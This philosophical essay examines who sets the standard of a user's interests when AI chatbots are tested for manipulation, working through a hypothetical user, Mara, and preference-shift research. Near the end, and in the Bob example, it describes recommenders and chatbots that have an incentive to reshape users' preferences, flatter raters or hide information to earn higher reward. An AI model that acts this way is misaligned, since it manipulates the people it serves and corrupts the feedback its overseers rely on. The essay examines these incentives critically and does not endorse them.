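# Who defines a user's interests: paternalism in welfare-based tests of AI manipulation

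## Why a test of manipulation needs a standard of the user's interests

Manipulation is getting people to think, feel or act as the manipulator wishes without forcing them or giving them good reasons. Philosophers and lawyers have long debated manipulation in advertising, medicine and politics. The debate now extends to AI systems, especially chatbots, which talk with people about their money, health, votes and loneliness. AI companies and academic researchers have begun to test these systems for manipulation. Some of the tests include a harm criterion, which counts an influence as manipulative only if, or partly because, it leaves the user worse off.

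Applying a harm criterion requires a standard of the user's interests for judging whether the user is better or worse off. "Interests" here means what is good for the user, which may differ from what the user is interested in. The user seldom chooses this standard. Critics therefore suspect that tests based on it are paternalistic, because the designers or researchers who choose it may substitute their own values for the user's.

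### What manipulation is

Philosophers usually begin by distinguishing manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion. A robber with a gun coerces his victim by leaving him no acceptable alternative. A doctor who explains the evidence for an operation uses rational persuasion, because the patient can weigh what she hears. Many kinds of influence fall between these two, and not all of them are sinister. For example, people dress up for job interviews, and anti-smoking campaigns print gruesome photographs that give smokers no new information. A definition of manipulation has to identify which kinds of influence in this middle ground are bad, or at least suspect.

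In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most attempts to define manipulation into three families. In bypassing accounts, manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. In trickery accounts, the manipulator leads the person into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago leads Othello into jealousy. In pressure accounts, the manipulator makes it harder to refuse, though not so hard as to amount to coercion, as people do when they nag or sulk.

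Each of these accounts has trouble with some example that people call manipulation (nagging, for instance, hides nothing and need not deceive anyone), and some philosophers have given up on a definition altogether. All three families describe how an influence works and leave out how the person fares afterwards. A man who nags his brother into seeing a dentist has still nagged him, even if the visit does the brother good.

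### Where harm comes in

The philosopher Anne Barnhill brought the manipulated person's interests into the definition of manipulation. She started from Noggle's trickery account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which describes manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, for instance, and guilt falls short if the person has done nothing to deserve it. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a draft for an ethics workshop, Barnhill thought this account was nearly right but too broad. She used a series of cases to narrow it, several of them fictional stories about President George W. Bush.

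In one of Barnhill's examples, the vice president gets Bush to approve an invasion by playing on his image of himself as a cowboy who makes the tough decisions. Barnhill counts that as manipulation. In another, an adviser tells Bush that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, and he approves the same invasion for that reason. Bush again falls well short of an ideal, since nobody should start a war to win votes. But Barnhill does not think the adviser has manipulated him, because the adviser led him to fall short in a way that serves his own interests.

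Barnhill considered revising the definition to require that the person end up acting against her own best interests. She rejected this because of a case in which a heart patient stubbornly refuses his medicine. A nurse asks him flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg, and he smiles and takes it. He is better off, but Barnhill still calls it manipulation. She therefore applied the condition to the kind of lapse rather than its result, requiring that the person fall short of an ideal "in ways typically not in her self-interest". She also added lapses that are likely to go against the person's interests in the present context, because of a case in which a treacherous adviser stirs up a competitive streak that usually serves Bush well but will ruin him in a televised debate. Her published definition of 2014, which Noggle quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, keeps both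 clauses.

These verdicts are Barnhill's intuitions, and a reader may well not share all of them. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a later contribution to the same debate, leaves out her word "typically" and summarises her view as the claim that manipulation must hurt the self-interest of the person manipulated. On that stronger reading, the nurse did nothing manipulative. A test based on the stronger reading needs evidence of how the particular user fared, whereas one based on Barnhill's own wording can also use evidence of how people tend to fare when someone flatters them or makes them feel guilty. Both tests require some view of what is in people's interests.

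One proposal for AI systems leaves harm out of the definition of manipulation and treats all intentional influence on users as manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that this would include a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster, because the program is designed to change what pupils believe. They treat harm as one of four dimensions along which notions of AI manipulation vary. The others are the system's incentives, its intent and its covertness, meaning how unaware people are of the way it influences them.

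The view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target also has problems, and Noggle knows of few, if any, defences of it. The debate over nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out) continues even when the people nudged are shown to benefit. Most people think that manipulating someone for her own good can still wrong her. If the manipulation also harms her, the wrong is worse.

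Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) built this division into a test at Google DeepMind, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by influencing someone manipulatively, whatever the result. They hold that every act of manipulation involves this harm, because the manipulator tries to subvert the other person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm is damage to the person's interests that results from the influence. For it to occur, the influence must change what the person believes or does, and the change must be detrimental to the person's self-interest. They cite Barnhill for the second condition.

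Akbulut and colleagues used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm in experiments with some 10,000 people. They had a good reason, since researchers may not inflict real harm on volunteers to measure it. But the proxy captures only the first condition. It counts a participant whom the chatbot talked into a better decision the same as one it talked into a worse decision. To tell the two apart, the experimenters would have needed a standard of the participants' interests.

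### The comparative definition of harm

On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. Richens and colleagues, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), describe this as the most widely accepted definition of harm, and Carroll and colleagues discuss it as a way of making harm measurable in AI systems. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it formally. An event is overall harmful for someone if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur, meaning the world where the event is missing and everything else stays as near as possible to how it was.

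Let W be a function that takes a course of events in a person's life and returns a number for how well things go for her. An influence harms the person if

W(with the influence) < W(without the influence).

The size of the harm is W(without) minus W(with). If that difference comes out negative, the influence has benefited her.

To apply the formula, a tester needs to know what would have happened otherwise. Comparing the user before and after doesn't show this, although both states can be measured. Carroll and colleagues observe that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are for the better, as when a reader of the news corrects a belief. The comparison can also miss harm. Suppose that a newcomer to a city would have made friends by spring, but a chatbot keeps her as lonely as she was when she arrived. A tester would find no change, even though she is worse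 off than she would have been without the chatbot.

The tester also needs to decide what "without" means. *Counterfactual harm* measures harm against a specified default action, on the ground that doing nothing is not always the natural comparison. For a system that recommends posts on social media, the default might be a random selection, the newest posts first, a competitor's system or no platform at all, and the verdict may change with the choice. Even this choice can involve a value judgement. If people would have drifted towards political extremes on their own, a tester who uses "natural" change as the baseline treats that drift as neutral.

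Last, the tester needs W, because the formula compares two lives without specifying what makes one better than the other. If we replace W with minus W, every harm counts as a benefit and vice versa, yet the inequality is still well formed. Nobody would propose minus W as a serious standard, but serious standards also disagree with each other, and neither the formula nor more data can settle the disagreement. A researcher who knew every detail of both lives, the one with the chatbot and the one without, would still have to decide which details count in the person's favour and by how much.

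This neutrality can be useful to philosophers, because it lets people with quite different theories of the good life share one definition of harm, but it is less useful to someone who has to produce a score. Rival accounts of harm exist, largely because the comparative account gives odd results in some cases, but switching to one of them would not help here. If harm means being in a bad state, whatever the alternative, the tester must still decide which states are bad.

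### Paternalism and the candidates for W

Paternalism is interfering with or overriding a person's choice or judgement for that person's own good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety is a stock example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three more exact conditions: the act interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, the actor does it without that person's consent, and the actor does it only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or in some way promote the person's interests, values or good. Some philosophers define paternalism more broadly. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* also covers interference with a person's decision-making, and acts that are contrary or merely indifferent to the person's values, preferences or desires.

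The condition about welfare depends on a standard of interests, and the helmet example shows that the choice of standard can affect which interference is justified. Suppose that a rider prefers safety to comfort but doesn't bother to fasten the strap. Making him wear the helmet overrides his choice but serves his own aim. The encyclopedia's entry on paternalism calls the view that permits only this kind of interference "weak" paternalism. Now suppose that the rider knows the risk and simply prefers the wind in his hair. Making him wear the helmet treats his aim as mistaken, which only a "strong" paternalist would allow. A W based on a person's own aims supports weak paternalism, while a W that comes from elsewhere can support either kind. But if a person's good includes making her own decisions, the interference itself lowers W, and whether it leaves her better off is no longer purely a question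 of fact.

The main candidates for W are of five kinds. Preference standards rate a person's life by how far she gets what she wants, whether she tells the researcher what that is (her stated preference) or the researcher infers it from her choices (her revealed preference). Endorsement standards depend on whether she approves afterwards of the influence or its result. Informed-preference standards depend on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Objective lists consist of things, such as friendship or knowledge, that are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Wellbeing scales score her answers to a questionnaire by rules that researchers fixed in advance.

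Carroll and colleagues lean towards asking users. A platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month and, after a change, whether they approve of that change. This would tie the notion of manipulation to what users say they want. They concede that the approach would still involve some value judgements, because it may be unethical to respect some of users' stated wishes.

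### The case of Mara

Mara is a hypothetical user, and her numbers are invented. Before she starts using a companion chatbot (a program that acts as a friend or partner in conversation), she says that she wants more close friends. She meets friends four times a month and scores 52 on a loneliness questionnaire that runs from 20 to 80, with higher scores meaning more loneliness. She then talks to the chatbot every night for three months. We assume that nothing would have changed without the chatbot, so her starting values also describe the life she would otherwise have led.

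| | Without the chatbot | After three months with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants more close friends | Yes | No |
| Meetings with friends per month | 4 | 1 |
| Loneliness score (20 to 80) | 52 | 46 |
| Her rating of the chatbot | None | 9 out of 10 |

W could measure how far Mara has what she said she wanted at the outset. She wanted more close friends, and the closest available figure is the number of times she sees the friends she has. W(without) is then 4 and W(with) is 1, so by this measure the chatbot has harmed her.

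If W is her freedom from loneliness, measured as 80 minus her questionnaire score, then W(without) is 28 and W(with) is 34, so by this measure the chatbot has done her good.

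## The charge of paternalism, premise by premise

A tester who wants one verdict on Mara's chatbot has to choose between these two scores. Suppose he chooses the one based on her meetings with friends and reports that the chatbot has harmed her. Mara, who gives it 9 out of 10, disagrees. In response to the report, the company retrains the chatbot to end conversations after half an hour and suggest that she ring a friend. The company has changed her evenings, supposedly for her own good, based on a measure she did not choose.

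Set out as an argument, the critics' complaint about such cases has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A harm criterion needs a standard of interests, W.
2. Someone other than the user picks W.
3. Where W and the user's own judgement disagree, the tester goes by W.
4. Companies or regulators use the verdict to train, restrict or condemn the system.
5. So the tester's values replace the user's.

### Natural change as a way round W

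One way to resist premise 1 is to measure how far a system moves people from where they would otherwise have gone, without judging whether the move is good or bad. Carroll and others tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show. They estimate how a user's preferences would shift if the system picked items at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. They propose these "natural preference shifts" as a candidate for what is safe. If a real recommender produces significantly different shifts, its designers should investigate, and they can also penalise such shifts in training. The designers don't seem to need to decide what is good for the user.

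In a simple version of the method, with invented numbers, a man spends 30% of his viewing time on politics. A random feed would lower that to 20%, and a recommender raises it to 40%. The penalty depends on the 20-point gap, so a recommender that left him at 20% would incur none. But a W that scored life with the random feed highest, and deducted points for any departure from it, would produce the same ranking. By that standard, no influence could do anyone good. A feed that drew a man out of a conspiracy theory would incur the same penalty as one that drew another man equally far in. The 2022 paper concedes a milder version of this point, that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete and that the method will therefore penalise some safe systems.

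A year later, Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that sorting influence into harmful, neutral and beneficial is value-laden, and that it will be politically fraught in realistic settings. They said this applies to the 2022 method too, because its values are hidden in its design choices. They said the same of a rival proposal, in which designers name a "delicate state", meaning the parts of a person, such as beliefs or moods, that the system should have no incentive to change. A designer who includes moods but not spending habits has made a judgement about what matters in a life. Premise 1 therefore holds for any test that includes a harm criterion, whether or not the tester writes W down.

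### Who picks the standard

Premise 2 is false if the tester asks Mara what she cares about and scores the chatbot by her answer. Similarly, Thaler and Sunstein require that nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves", and pragmatic subjectivism holds that public bodies should defer to each person's own idea of her good. Deferring to the user answers much of the charge, but the tester must still decide when to ask her.

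In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order something like a burger and chips. Because both instructions are hers, whoever builds or tests the assistant has to decide which one has authority. Carroll and colleagues call this a normative choice. It is a much smaller choice than picking a theory of the good life, but someone other than Alice is making it.

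Testers could also consult users in general. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of who has the standing to define flourishing, and names individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) recommends focus groups and participatory design to find out what people regard as manipulation. A W chosen by a panel of users deserves more respect than one a researcher chose alone. But if the panel outvotes Mara, W still reflects other people's view of her interests.

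The 2025 paper also gives a reason not to always defer to the user's judgement. It argues that if an AI system convinced its users that covert influence which bypasses their reason is legitimate persuasion, designers should not rewrite their whole theory of manipulation to match. This bears on premise 3, because if the user's judgement settled every disagreement, a system that was good enough at winning approval could never fail the test. A tester might instead report both judgements and withhold a verdict when they conflict. That would be honest, but it would leave the tester with no verdict on the users whom the system had won over most completely.

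The tester overlooks some disagreements with users because he starts by describing what they want and ends by describing what he thinks is good for them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses platforms whose design keeps people scrolling "when they do not want to", which is a standard based on the user's own wishes. The harms it lists are the lost opportunity to do the laundry and, over time, the loss of years to "mindless scrolling". Someone who had meant to do the laundry would agree that the first is a harm. But a nurse who scrolls for an hour after a night shift may find it restful and not consider it "mindless".

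### Skwire against Akerlof and Shiller

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller move between the same two standards in *Phishing for Phools*, their 2015 book on manipulation in markets. In a sentence on the first page, which Brenner (2015) quotes in *What if economists applied their own theories — to themselves?*, they say that people don't do what is really good for them and don't choose what they really want. They define "phishing", in a passage a World Bank blog post quotes, as getting people to do things that serve the phisherman's interest but not the target's, which is close to a harm criterion. The book's main claim is that competition makes phishing normal, because a firm that declines to exploit a weakness will lose business to one that does.

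Sarah Skwire found the book infuriating. In *Cinnabon, Caskets, Catfood, and the Tyranny of Experts*, a 2015 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, she accused its authors of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. The book criticises the Cinnabon chain for luring customers with the smell of cinnamon rolls without mentioning the margarine and the 880 calories. Skwire remarks that it leaves out the bakery at Whole Foods, a more upmarket shop. The book also describes funeral directors who arrange the caskets so that families will pick a showy one lined in velvet. Skwire asks what right its authors have to call that too much when they aren't the ones planning the funeral.

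Her best evidence is a study Maud Pember Reeves published in 1913 on the budgets of London's working poor, who spent up to a tenth of their household money on funeral insurance. Better-off observers called this squandering. Pember Reeves explained that these families were likely to lose a child, that the risk rose with poverty, and that a pauper's funeral denied the child dignity and respect. The observers had misjudged the spending because they did not know what it was for.

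Skwire's other cases are weaker. A review in The New York Review of Books notes that Cinnabon has not made its calorie counts easy to find, so some customers might choose differently if they knew them. Shiller bought a gourmet brand of cat food, tasted it, found it horrible and took this as a lesson about marketing. Skwire replies that he could have put two dishes in front of the cat. That would have shown which food the cat liked, but cats, like people, can like food that is bad for them.

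Skwire treats as one two objections that need different answers. The epistemic objection is that outsiders are often wrong about other people's good. The moral objection is that the decision belongs to the person whose life it is, even when an outsider would decide better. Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), reports both kinds of objection to seat belt and helmet laws. Choosers may know best what fits their values, or they may have a right to err and to direct their own lives. A review of *Phishing for Phools* by the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, also makes both objections. The review calls it a fallacy to suppose that people who choose badly for themselves will choose well once a government lets them choose for others. It adds that even if people are terrible at choosing, they own their lives.

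Evidence can help with the epistemic objection. A researcher who has followed thousands of chatbot users may know more than Mara about how a year of nightly conversations tends to affect people, but Mara knows more about whether her friends were worth seeing. The tester's verdict therefore deserves more trust when it depends on the first kind of fact than when it depends on the second. Evidence can't answer the moral objection, because the person who makes it has already granted that the tester is right.

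Akerlof and Shiller expected readers to find them condescending. They answer that many people end up with outcomes that "no one could possibly want", such as financial ruin or an early death from tobacco or alcohol. This is a fair reply to the epistemic objection, because a tester can know that a stranger would rather not be bankrupt without knowing much about her values. But it covers fewer cases than they suppose. Nobody wants lung cancer, but a smoker may want cigarettes enough to risk it, and her choice looks senseless only if one ignores what she got in exchange. The reply applies even less to an outcome such as seeing one's friends less often, which some people could want.

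In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle draws a caution from Skwire's post without saying who is right about the book. He warns that even if manipulation undermines people's autonomy, we have no reason to suspect that someone has been manipulated just because she chooses differently from what we think best. It would be ironic and unjust to use a concern for autonomy to dismiss the choices of people whose values or circumstances we don't understand.

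This counts against a tester who infers manipulation from a bad outcome. It counts less against one who first looks for a manipulative method, such as a false alarm, and asks about harm only when he has found one. For him, W cannot establish manipulation by itself, but it can still lead him to clear a chatbot that used such a method. Suppose the chatbot frightens Mara into bed at ten with an invented story about sleep and heart disease. She is furious when she finds out, but the tester clears the chatbot because he measures sleep, and she now sleeps longer. He has again put his values ahead of hers, this time by excusing an influence that she rejects.

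The philosopher Massimo Renzo would object to that acquittal even if Mara had wanted more sleep. According to Noggle, Renzo holds that manipulating someone into achieving a goal she already has still imposes an end on her, because it does not leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. In a related argument about AI assistants, London and Heidari (2023) hold in *Beneficent Intelligence* that assistance must help people advance the plans that matter to them, and that an attempt to help can otherwise become unjustified paternalism. Opponents of paternalism should therefore also worry about the manipulation that a harm criterion permits.

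### From a finding to a ban

Even if premises 1 to 3 are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because measuring someone does not interfere with her. A researcher who publishes the fact that Mara now sees less of her friends has not stopped her from doing anything, so he has not acted paternalistically on the definition that requires interference with liberty or autonomy. Mara can read the finding and carry on as before, and it may help her decide whether to do so.

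Retraining the chatbot is different because it takes away something Mara liked. Whether that is paternalistic depends on the motive, since nobody would call it paternalism if the company had shortened the conversations to save electricity. A legal ban goes further because she can't turn to a competitor. Both measures could still be paternalistic even though they restrict the company rather than Mara. A ban on making cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers to protect smokers from their own choices, which philosophers call impure paternalism.

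Measuring manipulation can also be a form of interference. When designers use the estimated preference shift as a training penalty, as the 2022 method allows, each measurement changes the system's behaviour without anyone asking whether the finding justifies the change. And a finding can wrong someone without restricting her. If a researcher announces that Mara's chatbot manipulated her, he implies that her good opinion of it counts for little. She may reasonably resent that, even though she is free to keep talking to it.

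### Engagement as the default

Defenders of harm criteria can also answer that testers who decline to choose a W leave the choice to someone else. Companies train their systems towards some goal whether or not anyone tests them for harm. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that recommenders that learn by trial and error generally receive a reward for engagement, such as clicks. Each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, which the system may already have changed.

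Their example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. By his original preferences the first step is worth −100, but by his new ones each later step is worth +100. A system that adds up these rewards over more than two steps does best by converting him. Approval ratings have a similar weakness. Mara rated the chatbot only after it had had months to influence her.

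Premise 2 is also true of the default, because Bob did not choose to have his clicks treated as the measure of what is good for him. If Akerlof and Shiller are right about competition, the company did not choose this freely either, since a rival would take its customers if it used a different measure. A critic who objects to a researcher's W has at least as much reason to object to one based on clicks.

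But this reply shows only that some standard will shape the chatbot, which does not justify any particular standard. Noggle makes a similar point about nudges. Some of their defenders argue that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so deliberately putting the healthy food there is not manipulative. Noggle answers that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door. Likewise, the tester still has to show that his W serves Mara better than her clicks and ratings, which at least come from her.

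### Soft paternalism

A different defence draws on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who distinguished soft from hard paternalism in *Harm to Self*. A hard paternalist would protect competent adults from the consequences of even their fully voluntary choices. A soft paternalist would interfere only when a choice is substantially non-voluntary, for instance because of ignorance or compulsion, or when a brief interference is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. Feinberg's distinction concerns whether the choice was the person's own, whereas the distinction between weak and strong paternalism in the helmet example concerned whose aims the interference served.

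The standard example of soft paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, the soft paternalist must let him cross.

In Mara's case, the defence is that manipulation made her choice less than voluntary. If so, a tester who sets aside her approval is protecting her from a choice that was not properly hers, rather than replacing her values with his own. This would answer both the moral and the epistemic objection, since people who insist on a right to make their own mistakes usually mean voluntary ones.

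The weak point is how the tester knows that Mara's choice was not voluntary. If he relies on a harm criterion, he may assume what the test was meant to show, by reasoning as follows. Mara's approval does not count because the chatbot manipulated her. Its influence was manipulation because it left her worse off. She is worse off because she sees less of her friends, and what she says about that does not count because the chatbot manipulated her.

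Bob's case shows how easy this mistake is to make. Carroll and Foote's group observe that the influence may look desirable if one changes the story but keeps the mathematics. If the system gives Bob lessons in a language he expects to hate and comes to love, instead of conspiracy theories, the rewards are still −100 before and +100 after, but few people will feel that it has robbed him of a voluntary choice. If the tester discounts Bob's approval in the original story only out of distaste for what he now approves of, the tester is a hard paternalist after all. The tester may have a better reason, though. If the system won Bob over with falsehoods, it left him ignorant in a way that would count for Feinberg too.

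A tester can avoid the circular reasoning with evidence of this kind, because it does not depend on W. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. A tester can check whether Mara knew that the company had designed the chatbot to discourage her from logging off, or whether the chatbot falsely told her that her friends were tired of her, without taking a view on how many friends a person ought to see. If the tester finds such evidence, the soft-paternalist reply succeeds. But the reply then relies on evidence about the method to discredit her approval, and uses W only to estimate the damage.

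How much of this evidence is enough remains open. Feinberg ranked ways of influencing people on a scale of force, from compulsion to simple requests. He put the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting them to act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, "somewhere in the manipulation or persuasion part of the scale". Some manipulated choices may therefore be voluntary enough to respect. He also thought that the more serious and less reversible a choice's risks are, the more voluntary it must be. To apply that rule to Mara, the tester has to judge how bad losing her friends would be for her, which again requires W.

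Brief interference demands less of the passer-by, who may hold the man just long enough to tell him about the bridge. The company could likewise show Mara her figures, explain how the chatbot keeps her talking and ask whether she wants to go on. It could do this before anyone had decided whether the chatbot manipulated her. But if she says yes, the tester has to decide how much weight to give her answer, since the chatbot may have changed what she wants.

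## Stated and revealed preferences, and influence that changes them

The tester could try to avoid relying on his own opinions about friendship or chatbots and judge Mara's life by her preferences instead. On this preference-satisfaction standard, W is higher for whichever of two lives she prefers, so he only has to find out which one that is.

Judging welfare by a person's own preferences looks like the least paternalistic standard available. Under it, a family that wants a velvet-lined casket is better off with one, whatever an economist thinks of it, and a hermit and a socialite each have their own measure of welfare, W. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, warn that economists who separate what people choose from what is good for them must either make paternalistic judgements or find some other measure of wellbeing.

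### Three kinds of evidence

The tester can ask Mara what she wants, watch what she chooses or collect her ratings of what she got. Asking is easy, but Mara can say she wants something without having to act on it. She may say that she wants more close friends because people are supposed to want that.

People give something up when they choose, but the tester has to interpret their choices. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues point out that programs that infer preferences from behaviour are generally built on the assumption that people choose more or less rationally and with full information. Such a program may infer that people like clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. People give ratings only after they have been influenced, and they may rate flattery highly.

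In Mara's case the three kinds of evidence conflict. She said she wanted more close friends, but she spends her evenings with the chatbot and rates it 9 out of 10. Some of this evidence may be unreliable, or all of it may be accurate because what she wants has changed.

### Two sets of preferences, two verdicts

Suppose Mara gives each of two possible lives a score out of ten, once in January, before she starts using the chatbot, and again in April. In one life she spends her free evenings with friends, and in the other with the chatbot.

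| | Life with friends | Life with the chatbot | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences in January | 8 | 5 | Loss of 3 |
| Her preferences in April | 4 | 9 | Gain of 5 |

The chatbot has harmed her by her January preferences, which give W(without) = 8 and W(with) = 5, but helped her by her April preferences, which give W(without) = 4 and W(with) = 9. Better measurement would not settle the disagreement, because both sets of ratings may be accurate. If the chatbot caused her preferences to shift, it also helped to create the standard by which it counts as having helped her.

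A tester could compromise by adding the two results, for a net gain of 2, but this assumes that a point in January is worth the same as a point in April. Mara may just rate things more generously in April. If we halve her April ratings to 2 and 4.5, she still prefers the chatbot in April, but the gain shrinks to 2.5 and the total becomes a loss of 0.5, even though her life and her wants are the same. To choose between these totals, the tester would need a common scale for the two sets of preferences, and nobody has one. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare two people's satisfaction.

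Carroll and colleagues note that scholars dispute both comparing a person's earlier and later selves and adding up their ratings. They also raise the problem of "strategic voting", since a self whose ratings count towards a total has a reason to exaggerate them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the different selves' preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but ask how anyone would choose the weights. In Mara's case, the tester's choice of weights determines the verdict. Even if we take her ratings at face value, the chatbot comes out as harmful if her January preferences get more than five-eighths of the weight, and as beneficial if they get less.

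He might look for a reason to trust one set more. If Mara's preferences changed because she learned something true about her friends, such as that they never intended to repay the money they borrowed from her, her April preferences would have the better claim. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that preferences can also change without learning or reasoning, in ways that leave people no better informed or more rational. If Mara just got used to company that is never tired or busy, he has no such reason to trust either set more.

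### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel designed a rule for judging the welfare of people whose choices conflict. Economists usually treat choices as evidence of what a person really wants, but Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by the choices themselves, so they need no theory of what lies behind them. Their rule ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

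In their notation, a choice situation (X, d) consists of a set of options X and an "ancillary condition" d. The condition is some feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner doesn't treat as relevant to welfare, such as the time of choosing or the way someone presents the options. C(X, d) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose in that situation. Then

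x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any relevant situation in which both x and y are available.

The statement x P* y means that x is "unambiguously chosen" over y. The paper proves that this ranking never forms a cycle, and that no other rule that respects every choice can rank more pairs of options.

Mara chooses her friends over the chatbot in January and the chatbot over her friends in April. Because these choices conflict, the rule ranks neither option above the other and does not determine whether the chatbot harmed her. Bernheim and Rangel intended the rule to work this way. They discuss a person who plans one thing the day before and does another when the time comes. Some people would trust the plan, because it was free of temptation, and others would trust the later choice, because only then did the person fully appreciate the reward. They write that "choice patterns alone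 cannot resolve that controversy".

The tester could avoid the contradiction by treating Mara's change as part of her circumstances, as the paper treats hunger. A person who eats when hungry and refuses food when full has not contradicted herself. On this reading, friends were best for Mara as she was in January, and the chatbot is best for her as she is now. But neither choice was about whether the change harmed her, which is what the tester wanted to know.

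Bernheim and Rangel also let the analyst discard some choices before applying the rule. Fewer choices mean fewer contradictions, so the rule can rank more options. They say an analyst might remove situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". If the tester discards Mara's April choices, the rule ranks her friends above the chatbot. But this reasoning is circular, like the soft paternalist's, because the tester may discard those choices as manipulated only if the chatbot manipulated her, which is what he was trying to find out. The company could just as easily discard her January choices on the ground that she hadn't yet tried the chatbot.

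The paper offers a partial way out of this circle. It proposes excluding a choice if the person misperceived her options, and it allows evidence from psychology or neuroscience to show that she did. Its example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. We don't need a theory of the good life to see that they didn't choose to be hit by a car. The same reasoning would let the tester discard Mara's choice if the chatbot had lied to her about her friends. It doesn't help him if Mara is right about both her friends and the chatbot and still prefers the chatbot.

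He could also go by what she chooses most often. Bernheim and Rangel doubt this method, partly because there are many ways to count choices and partly because a person may choose best in a rare situation. The method would also favour persistent influence. Mara has chosen the chatbot about ninety times after three months, and would have chosen it several hundred times after a year.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

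Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask what a designer should make an AI system aim for when the system can change what its user wants. The usual model for a system that learns from rewards is a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each change. Carroll and colleagues add the user's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers whatever affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. Mara's case is what they call "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no way of acting is best by every reward function the user could come to have.

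The designer must then decide which reward functions count at each moment. The paper compares eight ways to decide, which it calls notions of alignment. To see how they differ, suppose Mara's ratings are monthly scores and a system plans for twelve months. It can leave her with her friends or draw her in. If it draws her in, she spends the first month with her old preferences and the other eleven with her new ones.

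| Notion | Which preferences count | What the system does with Mara | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has each month | Draws her in (104 against 96) | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Draws her in (108 against 96) | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Leaves her with friends (96 against 60) | Locks in old preferences |
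| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Leaves her with friends (96 against 60) | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has each month, which must develop as they would have without the system | Leaves her with friends | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one month ahead | Leaves her with friends (8 against 5) | Can't foresee later costs |
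| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | Leaves her with friends | Often permits only inaction |

With real-time reward, drawing Mara in increases the system's total reward once it plans more than four months ahead, because by then the extra point she gives each month has made up for the bad start. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases with two reward functions, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change a person if she would give higher average scores after the change than she could ever give without it. They also suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it. This gives the chatbot an incentive to win raters over by flattering them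 or hiding information.

The lack of a common scale also affects the totals for the first two notions, because they compare scores from Mara's April preferences with scores from her January ones. If we halve her April ratings again, leaving her with her friends comes out better under both notions.

Most of the other notions leave Mara alone, but they do worse in other cases. One case, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves a man named Derek who has always wanted to be a poet, even at the cost of his happiness, but would hate the life once he was living it. An assistant that follows initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because it keeps acting on his original ambition. Assistants that follow natural shifts reward or myopic reward also push him into it. In another example, a therapy chatbot that follows initial reward learns the preferences of a man who approves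 of his own unhealthy habits of thought. It then encourages those habits, even if he would have come to question them.

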